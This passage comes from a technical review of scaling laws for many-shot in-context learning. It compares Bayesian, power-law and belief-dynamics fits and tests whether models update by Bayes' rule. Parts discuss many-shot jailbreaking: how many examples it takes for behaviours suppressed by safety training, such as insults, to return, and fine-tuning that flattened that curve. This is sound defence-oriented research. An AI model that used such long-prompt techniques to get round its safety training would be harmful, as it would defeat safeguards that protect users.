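shots. With P₊ = 0.9, P₋ = 0.3 and K = 1, this is about four shots. With K = 0.05, it is 84. The benefit is a fixed number of shots, however many the behaviour needed before, and another 100-fold cut adds only the same number again.

In the belief-dynamics model of Bigelow and colleagues, changing the bias b shifts the curve along the shot axis. With γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the formula for N* given earlier puts the transition at 25 shots when b is −4, about 56 when b is −6, and 100 when b is −8. Each equal decrease in b therefore raises the transition point by more shots than the last.

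These examples assume different amounts of training, so the next table compares them under the same assumptions. In every row, the behaviour starts with log-odds of −4 and switches at 25 shots before training. Training then lowers only the starting log-odds. For the power law, C is proportional to the absolute value of the starting log-odds, and the behaviour switches when NLL reaches a fixed level.

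| Starting log-odds | −4 | −6 | −8 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 25 | 38 | 50 | 75 |
| Belief dynamics, α = 0.25 | 25 | 43 | 63 | 108 |
| Belief dynamics, α = 0.5 | 25 | 56 | 100 | 225 |
| Power law, α = 0.5 | 25 | 56 | 100 | 225 |
| Power law, α = 0.25 | 25 | 127 | 400 | 2,025 |

The last two formulas agree when α is 0.5, but changing α has opposite effects in them. In the power law, a smaller α means the model learns more slowly from examples, so it needs many more of them to overcome a higher starting level. In belief dynamics, a smaller α means later examples keep more of their weight, so the model needs fewer examples to overcome the bias.

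The formulas disagree far more for long prompts. To keep the behaviour less likely than its alternative for 1,000 shots, a developer would need starting log-odds of −160 under the Bayesian row, or a prior of about 10^(−70). Under belief dynamics with α = 0.5, the developer would need only −25, or a prior of about 10^(−11). A developer could test which formula is closer by fitting each one to a model's curve from before safety training, adjusting only the starting level to match the trained model, and checking which better predicts where the trained model switches.

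In all the formulas, changing the rate of learning can matter more than changing the starting point. Halving K in the Bayesian law doubles the number of shots needed for the behaviour to return, and halving γ in the unsteered belief-dynamics example quadruples it, from 25 to 100. If the rate falls to zero, the behaviour never returns.

### Does training change only the prior?

The clearest support comes from small transformers whose correct priors were known. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on labelled sequences, a quarter of which followed a more complex kind of rule, then continued training without those sequences. After 20,000 steps of continued training, the models behaved as if the prior for the complex kind had fallen from 0.25 to 10^(−7.4), but their response to evidence closely matched that of an ideal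 Bayesian learner with the new prior. If each example tripled the odds in favour of the complex kind, the models would need only about 15 more examples to reach even odds than they did before the reduction.

The same experiment separated the effects of the data and the training objective. Rewarding the models for the probability they placed on the correct label, instead of its logarithm, multiplied their log-odds by eight to ten but left the prior unchanged. The temperature check was designed to detect this sharpening. Returning to the original data and objective restored the models' behaviour within 200 to 600 steps, so the training had suppressed their ability to use the complex rules without erasing it.

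It is less clear that this applies to full-sized language models. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave base and instruction-tuned models sequences of biased coin tosses. They attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors rather than faulty updating, which fits the idea that instruction tuning doesn't change how models update. But predicting coin tosses is not a behaviour that developers try to suppress.

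*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found broader changes when it compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned models could still use examples to perform general tasks, but they were worse at adapting to examples that reflected a particular person's preferences or another unusual pattern of answers. A lower prior could explain this if a few more examples closed the gap. If the gap remained on long prompts, the rate of learning or the final level must also have changed.

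In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. They used supervised fine-tuning on all three, plus DPO or RL on some. The models soon favoured the trained side by default. With further training, they also became worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the other side.

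A very low prior could cause that failure by itself, since an instruction may be too weak to overcome it. But in most cases where instructions failed, the models also could not identify which of two answers expressed the requested view. This looks more like a change in the models' knowledge of the task. Extra training on identification alone restored much of their ability to follow the instructions while mostly preserving their default answers. These experiments used instructions instead of shots, so they don't measure a change in K or in an exponent. Still, they make it hard to argue that strong training affects only a prior.

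### Training that flattened the slope

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* contradicts the finding that fine-tuning does not change the exponent. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot prompts with an appropriate final answer, and others were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's general abilities. They then fitted a straight line to the log of the average NLL per token against the log of the number of shots.

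On the insult questions, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001 after the extra training, so additional examples no longer made insults more likely. Two language models judged whether the responses were appropriate. Without the extra training, 98% were appropriate at zero shots, 58% at four and 3–4% at 48. With it, 97–100% were appropriate at 48 shots. Before the training, behaviour changed almost completely even though the slope was close to zero, so a small exponent measured on long answers is weak evidence of safety.

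The model could still learn from harmless examples. With up to 64 examples, it did as well as before on a task where it had to infer from the examples alone that it should label digits as odd or even. Its scores on a standard conversation test did not change significantly, but the judges usually preferred the original model's answers in long, ordinary conversations.

After training, the slope remained on only one of three sets of harmful requests, where it was −0.011. Ackerman and Panickssery extended that line and estimated that the behaviour would begin to return at about 256 shots, which would take roughly four times the 8,192 tokens they allowed.

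Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result to their training data, which presented the examples in more varied formats. Prompt length is another plausible explanation. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten shots and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65, depending on the dataset, and tested on no more than 48. They therefore never tested their model on prompts longer than those it was trained on. They acknowledge that the slope might turn downward again on longer prompts, but point out that Anil and colleagues saw no such change in larger models, even at hundreds of shots.

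## When do the curves fail?

Measured accuracy often rises, peaks and then falls as examples are added. The power laws, the Bayesian law and the belief-dynamics model cannot fit the fall, because in them more examples can only make the demonstrated answer more likely.

### Curves that turn down

*AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B with up to 1,024 examples. The table shows the model's accuracy at judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and solving math problems (MathQA).

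| Shots | 0 | 8 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 16.9% | 48.4% | 48.8% | 54.2% | 55.0% |
| QNLI | 20.3% | 54.1% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| MathQA | 1.2% | 35.0% | 48.3% | 23.2% | out of memory |

On MathQA, doubling the examples from 256 to 512 halved the score, while the CoLA score kept rising slowly. On GSM8K, the same model's score fell from 45.6% with no examples to 30.5% with eight, then rose to 58.1% with 512.

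*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, for example by making the plus sign mean multiplication, and had models infer the new rule from examples. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 18.4% with no examples to 32.7% with 64, then dropped sharply after 128, half of the 256 that fit in its context window. Qwen2.5 0.5B fell from 8.0% with 64 examples to 1.8% with 512, which was worse than its score with none. But GPT-5 rose from 19.8% with no examples to 83.3% with 64 and 87.2% with 512.

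In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) used solved mathematics problems as examples and averaged 20 runs. The performance of four models with up to 8 billion parameters peaked and then declined as examples were added. Performance also dropped sharply beyond about 900 examples for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 built for very long prompts. Hu and colleagues conclude that language models learn well from a few examples but not from many. The GPT-5 results suggest that this conclusion is too general, although it may hold for many small open models.

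Arora and colleagues left out the last 10% of the context window because many models got worse there. Their published errors therefore don't cover the region where a law that can't predict a decline in performance would probably do worst.

### Length alone can cause the decline

Long prompts might do worse because they are long, or because the added examples are poor. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, using 318 mathematics problems. The worked example for each problem was a variant that needed the same method of solution. One copy of the example improved accuracy substantially. The first extra copies also helped, but as the prompt grew, accuracy fell below its level with no examples.

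This is an awkward result for the Bayesian law, because a prompt that repeats one example is exactly the case its derivation covers.

The decline can also begin long before the context window is full. Zhang and colleagues gave Ministral 3 8B worked examples with long solutions. Its score fell from 68.5% with one example to 26.5% with three, as the average prompt length rose from 3,807 to 11,112 tokens. With three examples, the model answered a worked problem instead of the new one in 64% of its responses, compared with 15% with one example. The model accepts much longer prompts, so discarding the last 10% of the window would not have removed the decline.

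### Declines that begin with the first example

In models that read images as well as text, adding examples can lower accuracy, and the first example can cause most of the drop. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, had Qwen2-VL-2B sort photographs into four categories. It was right 94% of the time with no examples, 43% with one correctly labelled example and 38% with 64. A curve measured from one shot onward would have looked nearly flat because it left out the initial drop.

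Eight of the 11 open models got at least slightly worse on this task, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at 96%. Rostami also reports a decline in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single run with at most eight examples and 40 test images.

Larger image models can behave differently. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested one model of roughly 30 billion parameters from each of five families. Many of the images, such as one of a peacock with three legs, contradicted what a model would have learned in training. Sixteen in-context examples raised accuracy by 9.7 to 30.3 percentage points.

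When Qwen3-VL 32B counted animals' legs, 16 examples raised its accuracy by 32.6 points on altered images but lowered it by 7.0 points on ordinary ones. A formula fitted to the average accuracy across both kinds of image would wrongly forecast improvement on each.

### Classification and reasoning tasks

Most evidence that accuracy keeps rising with many examples comes from classification. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared classification tasks, such as sorting bank customers' messages by topic, with mathematics problems and questions about detective stories. Each mathematics and detective-story example included a written chain of reasoning.

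Models without special training in reasoning improved steadily on classification with more examples, but their results on the reasoning tasks were unstable and often fell. Even Llama 3.3 70B lost accuracy on mathematics, so small model size does not fully explain the declines. The plots comparing the two kinds of task rescale each task's scores by that task's average and spread, so they show the direction of the changes better than their magnitude.

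Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, did much better. QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently on mathematics as examples were added. Qwen3-14B went from 66.2% on geometry with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, while writing 24% fewer reasoning tokens. With reasoning switched off, it scored 65.8% with the same 128 examples. Switching reasoning off lowered its score less on number theory (from 91.3% to 88.2%) and made no difference on the detective stories, so the benefit of reasoning depends on the task even for one model.

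Chung and colleagues put the same examples in five random orders and measured how much accuracy varied. The variation stayed low for classification, but on reasoning tasks it grew with the number of examples, even in reasoning models. None of the formulas has a term for order, so a curve that fits average accuracy well may still be far off for an individual long prompt.

Length may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of task. One geometry example was about 30 times as long as a bank message, so 128 geometry examples take up about as much space as 3,840 bank messages. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (Honda, Murakami and Zhang, 2025) reports a similar difference, with 1,000 sentence-pair examples taking about 45,000 tokens and 150 reasoning examples taking about 70,000. The number of shots is therefore a poor guide to where a curve will turn down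 on a different task.

For strong models, many curves are flat. Honda and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on several standard collections of reasoning tasks, and only eight tasks gained more than one percentage point from many examples instead of a few. On those eight, average accuracy rose from 87.1% with eight examples to 91.0% with 100 or 150. Honda and colleagues know of no precise way to identify such tasks in advance and recommend a trial on a small sample.

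### Likelihood is not a success rate

Even a formula that fits perfectly may describe the wrong quantity. Anil and colleagues fitted their power law to the NLL of particular answers written in advance. They measured how often a model actually produced the behaviour separately, using a classifier to judge its responses. On a yes-or-no question the two are nearly the same, because there is essentially one way to give the demonstrated answer. A long answer can take a huge number of forms, and the probability of one of them is a product of two factors:

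probability of the specified answer = r × s

Here r is the rate at which the model gives any answer of that kind, and s is the share of those answers that use the specified wording. The NLL is therefore −ln r − ln s. The table starts with a rare behaviour and shows two ways examples might change it.

| | Rate r | Share s | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the examples | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 18.4 |
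| After: the behaviour spreads | 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 |
| After: only the wording changes | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 13.8 |

The NLL falls by the same amount in both cases, but the model always shows the behaviour in one and shows it as rarely as before in the other. The fall is small for such a large change in behaviour. If the NLL fell this much between one shot and 64, a straight line on log-log axes would have an exponent of only 0.07. This may be one reason Ackerman and Panickssery measured slopes close to zero while behaviour changed almost completely.

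Summed NLL also grows with the length of the answer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the NLL is 1.1 for a 10-token answer and 21.1 for a 200-token one, although the model predicts each token equally well. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect but can hide a large change in the token that matters most. Suppose the first token of a 200-token answer determines whether the model complies or refuses. Raising that token's probability from 0.01 to 0.9, while the others stay at 0.9, makes compliance 90 times as likely but lowers the NLL per token only from 0.128 to 0.105.

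Averaging over questions adds another discrepancy. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.0001 on the other half, the average NLL is 4.66. Converting that back to a probability gives 0.009, but the average probability is 0.45.

NLL is still useful for behaviours too rare to show up in a sample of responses. But to forecast how often a behaviour occurs, researchers need to measure both its NLL and its rate on some of the same prompts and check that the relationship between them holds as the number of examples grows.

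### Examples that carry less evidence

The formulas include the number of examples but not how much each one adds. When Anil and colleagues drew all their examples from one narrow topic, the examples did not change the model's behaviour on a different topic. A curve measured with examples and test questions from the same source can therefore badly overestimate the effect of narrower examples.

Correlated examples cause a subtler problem. Ten consecutive messages to a help desk may all concern the same fault, so a model would learn less from them than from ten unrelated messages. *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the loss for linear regression. Each example pairs a list of numbers with a noisy weighted sum of them, and the model has to use the examples to predict the sum for a new list.

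They analysed linear attention, a simplified form of the attention used in language models. When the new list is independent of the examples, n correlated examples give the same error as a smaller number of independent ones, which they call the effective context length:

n_eff = n (1 + σ²) / (k₂ + σ²)

The noise in the answers has variance σ², and k₂ measures how strongly the examples are correlated. (The original paper writes ℓ for n and ρ for σ².) The value of k₂ is the sum of an example's squared correlations with every example in the prompt, including its correlation of 1 with itself, averaged over all the examples. Independent examples have k₂ = 1, so n_eff equals n.

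Suppose a prompt has 100 examples, σ² is 0.1, and examples k places apart have a correlation of 0.8ᵏ.

| Correlation between neighbours | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₂ | 1.00 | 1.66 | 4.46 | 9.08 |
| Effective context length | 100 | 63 | 24 | 12 |

If the effective length is a constant fraction of n, a power law keeps its exponent and only its amplitude changes. With α = 0.5, reducing 100 examples to an effective 24 roughly doubles the amplitude. In the Bayesian law, a change in the efficiency K could account for the same effect. A curve fitted to shuffled examples would therefore give forecasts that are too optimistic for correlated ones. With these numbers, the model would need about four times as many shots as forecast.

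Correlations that extend across the whole prompt are more serious. If every pair of examples had a correlation of 0.5, k₂ would grow almost in proportion to n. The formula would give an effective length of about four whether the prompt had 100 examples or 1,000, so the curve would flatten even though the model could still learn from independent examples. These figures are rough because the derivation assumes that k₂ stays fixed as the prompt grows, and Letey and colleagues warn that their theory can break down when it doesn't.

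Letey and colleagues found that correlation reduced error when it included the test question. If the question resembles recent examples, their answers are a good guide to its answer. The gain was modest with linear attention but much larger with softmax attention, the standard kind in language models, which can give most of its weight to the examples most like the question. Real prompts may combine both effects, with similar examples repeating much of the same information but helping a lot with the answer. The experiments used artificial numerical data, so the exact formula may not carry over to examples written in words.

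### Fitting within a stated range

Defenders of fitted curves can reply that an empirical law need only hold within a stated range. Engineers still use Boyle's law, for example, even though it fails at high pressure. Arora and colleagues applied this principle when they excluded the end of the context window, and anyone could likewise fit the QNLI curve only up to 256 shots.

This defends the curve well as a description but greatly weakens it as a forecast. A power law with no floor, drawn through the QNLI error rates at eight and 256 shots, predicts an accuracy of 84% at 1,024 shots, but the model scored 67%. Those two measurements don't show where the useful range ends, and measuring at 1,024 shots to find out would leave nothing to forecast. A compromise that limits the testing is to measure one or two very long prompts and use the formula to estimate the results in between, which replaces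 extrapolation with interpolation.

Besides prompt length, the stated range should specify the model, the task, the source and order of the examples, and the quantity measured. It should also set limits on any steering or further training, since the belief-dynamics model fails under strong steering and all four laws fitted less well after heavy DPO. A team that writes its own prompts can keep to these conditions, but a developer forecasting the return of a suppressed behaviour has much less control because users choose the prompt's length and content.

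## Does a good Bayesian fit show that a model reasons by Bayes' rule?

Someone who calls a language model Bayesian could be making any of three claims. The first is that the model's in-context learning curve follows a formula derived from Bayes' theorem. The second is that its successive predictions are consistent with one another in the way Bayes' rule requires. The third and strongest is that the model computes a posterior somewhere in its activations. Researchers can test the second claim using only the model's outputs, but testing the third takes experiments on its internals.

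A good Bayesian fit to a learning curve is weak evidence that a model reasons by Bayes' rule, because different learners can produce the same curve. For example, a Bayesian learner predicting coin tosses might start with every possible bias equally likely, so after h heads in t tosses it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(t + 2). A run counter looks only at the current run. After r identical results in a row, it gives that result a probability of (r + 1)/(r + 2) on the next toss. If the first 100 tosses are all heads, the two learners make the same predictions throughout, and both end up giving heads a probability of 0.99. If the next toss is tails, the Bayesian learner's probability of heads falls to 0.98 and the run counter's falls to 0.33.

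In-context learning curves usually come from prompts where every example shows the same behaviour, and on such prompts these two learners have identical curves.

### What the original theorem proves

The proof by Xie and colleagues, which started this line of work, assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly, so it describes an ideal predictor of that text rather than a trained network. It shows that the predictor's top answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows without limit, provided the examples distinguish the task clearly enough from other possible tasks. The theorem does not give the probability of an answer at 50 or 100 shots, which a forecast requires. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophical study, adds that the result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

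Arora and colleagues say that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with how language models behave, but they do not claim to have proved that the models are Bayesian learners, because non-Bayesian laws fit equally well. In the same discussion, they write that their law's parameters "mean something" and can shed light on a model's internal workings. But the fit doesn't establish that a model is Bayesian, so it can't by itself show that the fitted ρ is a prior.

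### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested coherence directly in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Their test applies to exchangeable data, whose order carries no information, such as the results of patients in a randomised trial. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who treats an unlimited sequence as exchangeable predicts exactly as if they had a prior over some hidden quantity, such as a coin's bias, and updated it by Bayes' rule.

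Exchangeability implies the martingale property, which requires a learner's current prediction to equal the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by the probability it gives each result. Suppose the Bayesian learner has seen 15 heads in 50 tosses, so its probability of heads is 0.308. Another head would raise this to 0.321 and a tail would lower it to 0.302, and the weighted average of the two is 0.308. *Martingale Score* (2025) explains that nobody should therefore be able to predict the direction of a Bayesian's next update from its current belief alone. The run counter violates the martingale property, because after one head it gives heads a probability of 0.67 but its possible next predictions average 0.61.

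Falck and colleagues gave six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, a series of results and had them generate more. They then checked whether the generated results drifted beyond the range that chance would allow, which they set using a Bayesian predictor.

- After 50 coin tosses, most models stayed within the range over the next 25. GPT-4 was the main exception. Over the next 100 tosses, departures were more frequent.
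- On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian predictions in other settings.
- On short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed.

They also measured uncertainty, using the spread of estimates across many generated continuations. For a Bayesian learner, the spread should shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations. It shrank more slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. An efficiency coefficient like K in the Bayesian scaling law can't explain the slower rate, because it would widen the spread by the same factor at every prompt length.

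Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their weakest evidence is the failures on long continuations, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of an error at each toss has a 22% chance of making at least one over 25 tosses and a 63% chance over 100. They acknowledge this and rely mainly on the shorter continuations.

Someone who thinks a coin's bias may change partway through has reason to care about the order of the flips, so they can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still fail a test designed for exchangeable data. The results therefore count only against Bayesian inference about a fixed source. That is still the relevant kind for forecasting, because the Bayesian scaling law assumes a fixed task and independent examples.

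The fitted law can violate the martingale property, which requires the next predictions to average to the current one. Suppose two equally likely tasks give an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, so the current prediction is 0.60. If K is 1, the next predictions also average 0.60. The K fitted to a Llama model on LogiQA was 1.5. If that value applies whichever answer comes next, the next predictions average 0.614. A K other than 1 can have causes other than incoherence, but a close fit with such a K is poor evidence of coherence.

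### Coin tosses with a changing bias

The coin-toss study by Gupta and colleagues is more favourable to the Bayesian view. They used open models and read the probability of heads directly from the outputs. Every model favoured heads when the prompt contained no tosses. Describing the coin's bias in words had little effect on base models, which usually kept the probability of heads at 60–80%. Including actual tosses had much more effect. Three clearly improved the predictions, although even 100 did not make them fully match the true bias.

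They then showed the models 100 tosses in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a fixed coin did not match the models' predictions. A modified version, which multiplies all earlier counts by a discount γ before adding each new toss, matched some models' predictions almost perfectly. The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, where 1 means no discount, and was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the average probability of heads that each rule would give after the change.

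| Tosses since the change | 0 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| γ = 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Discounting older tosses works well here because the coin changes. With a fixed coin it wastes evidence, since the total weight of all past tosses cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). That limit is about eight tosses for Llama-3.1-8B and about two for its instruction-tuned version, whose γ was 0.47. Gupta and colleagues mainly blame poor priors, but a discount this strong is a substantial departure from Bayesian updating. They fitted γ only to sequences in which the coin changed, so the discount may be weaker when the coin stays the same.

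The discount matters for forecasting because it limits the total evidence, which the Bayesian scaling law and the belief-dynamics model don't do. With γ = 0.88, the total levels off at the evidence of about eight examples, so a behaviour that needed ten would never take over. A discount this strong can't apply to every task, because Anil and colleagues measured curves that kept falling well beyond eight shots.

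The martingale test also misses learners that discount old tosses. Such a learner has the martingale property, even though the order of the tosses affects its predictions. Only the check on uncertainty would detect the discounting, because the learner's uncertainty stops shrinking.

### How much do the violations cost?

More recently, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) also found that language models generally broke Bayes' rule when updating beliefs in context. Exact agreement may be too strict a standard, however. *Position* (2025) reports that even networks trained specifically to make Bayesian predictions slightly violate the martingale property over the first few steps.

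Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, argue that the useful question is how much a violation worsens a model's predictions. They measure this as the extra NLL compared with a Bayesian predictor. If the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.70, a model that gives 0.60 has an extra NLL of about 0.02 per toss on average, while one that gives 0.98 has an extra 0.58. They found that predictions were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw observed frequency, especially when there were few observations. With many observations, the two are nearly equal. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the Bayesian answer is 0.696 and the observed frequency is 0.700, so it is hard to tell from a long prompt which one a model resembles.

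The size and direction of the error vary between models. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 tosses one at a time. Predictions usually moved in the right direction, but those from smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while those from larger models often moved too close to 0 or 1. A correction estimated on a small model could therefore worsen forecasts for a larger one.

### Can any prior explain the response?

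In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li and colleagues tested the meaning of "prior" more directly. Their prompts listed positions from 1 to 16, each with one of two labels. Under a simple rule, the label changes once, at a threshold, while a richer rule also has it change back at a higher position. A random 8% of labels were wrong. If the labels at positions 14 and 15 repeatedly break the simple rule, a richer rule can explain both and predict the label at 16.

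One test used pairs of prompts that were equally likely under every simple rule. In one prompt of each pair, a richer rule could explain the anomalies, and in the other none could. The score κ is the difference between the model's log-odds on the two prompts, divided by the same difference for an exact Bayesian predictor. A Bayesian learner that gives the richer rules a low prior starts with a low κ, which rises as anomalies accumulate. With a prior of 0.02, κ is 0.35 after one anomalous position and 1.00 after four. Each prior produces a different curve of κ against the number of anomalies, so if a model's weak response is due to a low prior, its measurements should follow one of these curves.

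None of the 18 curves from Qwen 3 8B and its base model did. Neither did any of the 126 curves from 14 versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two other families of open models. The table gives κ with three anomalous positions.

| Learner | κ |
|---|---|
| Bayesian, prior of 0.005 or more | above 0.80 |
| OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 | 0.09–0.43 |
| Qwen 3 8B and its base model, with demonstrations | 0.17–0.26 |
| Qwen 3 8B base, no demonstrations | 0.41 |
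| Qwen 3 8B, no demonstrations | 0.49 |

The models reacted to anomalies, but they also changed their predictions at positions where the richer rule and the simple one agree. Small transformers that Li and colleagues trained on the task did follow the Bayesian curves. One whose training rarely included richer rules went from 0.33 with one anomalous position to 0.95 with four, close to the Bayesian values for a prior of 0.02. The test can therefore detect a low prior.

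Attributing a language model's weak response to a low prior leads to a wrong forecast as well as a wrong interpretation. With a low prior, a few more anomalies should produce nearly the full Bayesian response, but Qwen 3 8B reached only 0.68 even with five anomalous positions. However, Li and colleagues varied only the prior of the richer rules and kept the list of possible rules fixed. A Bayesian learner with a different list might respond as the language models did, so the result rules out a low prior on these rules as the explanation, but not every Bayesian account.

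### Recovering a prior from generated data

Matching predictions is not enough to identify a prior. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair, and another thinks it is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Both give the first toss a 50% chance of heads, but after one head, the second person is certain that the next toss will be heads too.

In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) recover the beliefs implied by a model's own output. They start with an empty prompt, have the model generate a long series of coin tosses, and record the share of heads. The distribution of this share over many repetitions is the model's implied prior. Starting from a prompt that already contains some tosses gives the implied posterior. In a small transformer trained on coins whose biases were spread evenly between 0 and 1, both closely matched the correct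 distributions.

The method requires the generated data to be at least approximately exchangeable in the long run. For example, the continuations of a learner with γ = 0.88 eventually settle into almost all heads or almost all tails, so the method would imply that the learner believes every coin has two heads or two tails, although nothing in its ordinary predictions suggests this. On unfamiliar regression prompts, Aswadi and colleagues recovered a posterior that matched neither of their two references, and they could not tell whether the model or the method was responsible. It is unknown whether the method works on large language models, and the drift that Falck and colleagues found is a reason to doubt it.

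The martingale property gives a precise reason to use the word "prior". *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) explains that a predictor with this property behaves as if it held beliefs about a hidden variable, even if nothing in its training mentioned one. If the predictor lacks the property, a fitted ρ may describe only where a curve starts.

### When a fitted prior earns its name

A formula can predict a model's behavior well even if the model doesn't reason the way the formula describes. The Bayesian formula predicts the run counter's curve perfectly as long as every toss is heads, and fails badly once a prompt contains a tail. Similarly, a developer can use the Bayesian scaling law on prompts like those used to fit it without assuming that the model is Bayesian. But using the fitted prior to predict the effect of mixed examples or a new instruction does require that assumption.

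In one case, the evidence for a real prior is fairly good. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) studied numerical predictions in which the variable names suggested one relationship and the examples showed another, and measured the share of each prediction that came from the names. A Bayesian model fitted to prompts with up to five contradicting examples predicted this share for prompts with 8 to 20, and four of the five language models behaved consistently with Bayesian updating. The names gave an independent reason to expect a particular starting belief, and the Bayesian model was tested on prompts that were not used to fit it.

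Researchers could test the Bayesian scaling law in a similar way by adding an instruction that should change only the prior, keeping the examples the same, and refitting the curve. If ρ changed while K and the per-example probabilities stayed the same, it would be much easier to defend calling ρ a prior.

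## Can a power law be derived from how attention heads work?

After measuring their power laws, Anil and colleagues tried to derive one from a simplified attention head. Their April 2024 preprint predicts an exponent of 1 for identical examples and 1/2 for varied ones. The version published at the NeurIPS conference that year replaces this derivation with another, which gives an exponent of 1 in both cases.

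### One head that takes an average

The toy model assumes that everything the model learns from the examples reaches the final question through a single attention head. The head scores each token and uses the softmax function to convert the scores into weights that add up to one, with each weight proportional to e raised to the token's score. Its output is the weighted sum of one vector per token.

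Here the head reads a vector v_i from each of the n shots and a vector v₀ from the start token, a marker at the beginning of the prompt.

1. Every shot has the same score, a₁, and the start token has the score a₀. Let c = e^(a₀−a₁), so the start token counts for as much as c shots.
2. The start token's weight is then c/(n + c), and each shot's weight is 1/(n + c).
3. The head's output is h_n = c/(n + c) × v₀ + n/(n + c) × (average of the v_i).
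4. As n grows, the start token's weight shrinks to zero and the output approaches v, the mean vector for a shot.
5. The rest of the network turns the output into a probability, f(h_n). Close to v, a smooth function is nearly a straight line, so f(h_n) ≈ f(v) + f′(v)(h_n − v).

The last step makes the gap in probability proportional to the gap in the head's output. (The original also multiplies each vector by a fixed matrix, which doesn't affect the argument.)

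With c = 10, the start token keeps half the weight at 10 shots, about 9% at 100 and 1% at 1,000.

If the examples are identical, their average is exactly v, so only the start token makes the output differ from v. The difference is c/(n + c) × (v₀ − v), which is close to a constant divided by n on long prompts, so the exponent is 1. An induction head reading one token repeated many times would behave this way.

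Varied examples add another source of error. In a prompt such as "banana: yellow, grass: green, blood: red", each shot's vector combines a shared part, "name the colour", with a part specific to that shot, such as "say red". By the central limit theorem, the average of n independent vectors typically differs from its mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n. This error shrinks more slowly than the start token's contribution, so the preprint gives an exponent of 1/2.

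NLL has the same exponent as the probability, provided the limiting probability is above zero. Its floor is −ln f(v).

### Averaging removes the exponent of one half

The 1/√n error has a random direction, so it raises the probability of the answer on some prompts and lowers it on others. These changes cancel in the published curves, which are averages over many prompts.

In the NeurIPS version, Anil and colleagues therefore add one more term to the expansion. That term depends on the square of the error, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. An error proportional to 1/√n has a square proportional to 1/n, and the start token's contribution is also proportional to 1/n, so the average curve should have an exponent of 1 whether or not the examples vary.

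For instance, suppose the log-odds of an answer are the average of one number per shot, and these numbers have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3. The NLL then approaches 0.127 as the number of shots grows.

| Shots | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance of one prompt's NLL from the limit | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| Distance of the average NLL from the limit | 0.0047 | 0.0012 |

Quadrupling the number of shots halves the first distance but quarters the second. The exponent of 1/2 describes how widely individual prompts scatter, and researchers could check this by measuring the spread between prompts at each length.

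### Where the derivation is weakest

The straight-line approximation in step 5 is accurate only when the head's output is already close to its limit. To see how much this matters, suppose the examples are identical, c is 10, and the log-odds depend linearly on the output, starting at −4 and approaching 4.

| Shots | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
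| NLL above its floor | 3.29 | 0.67 | 0.019 | 0.0015 |

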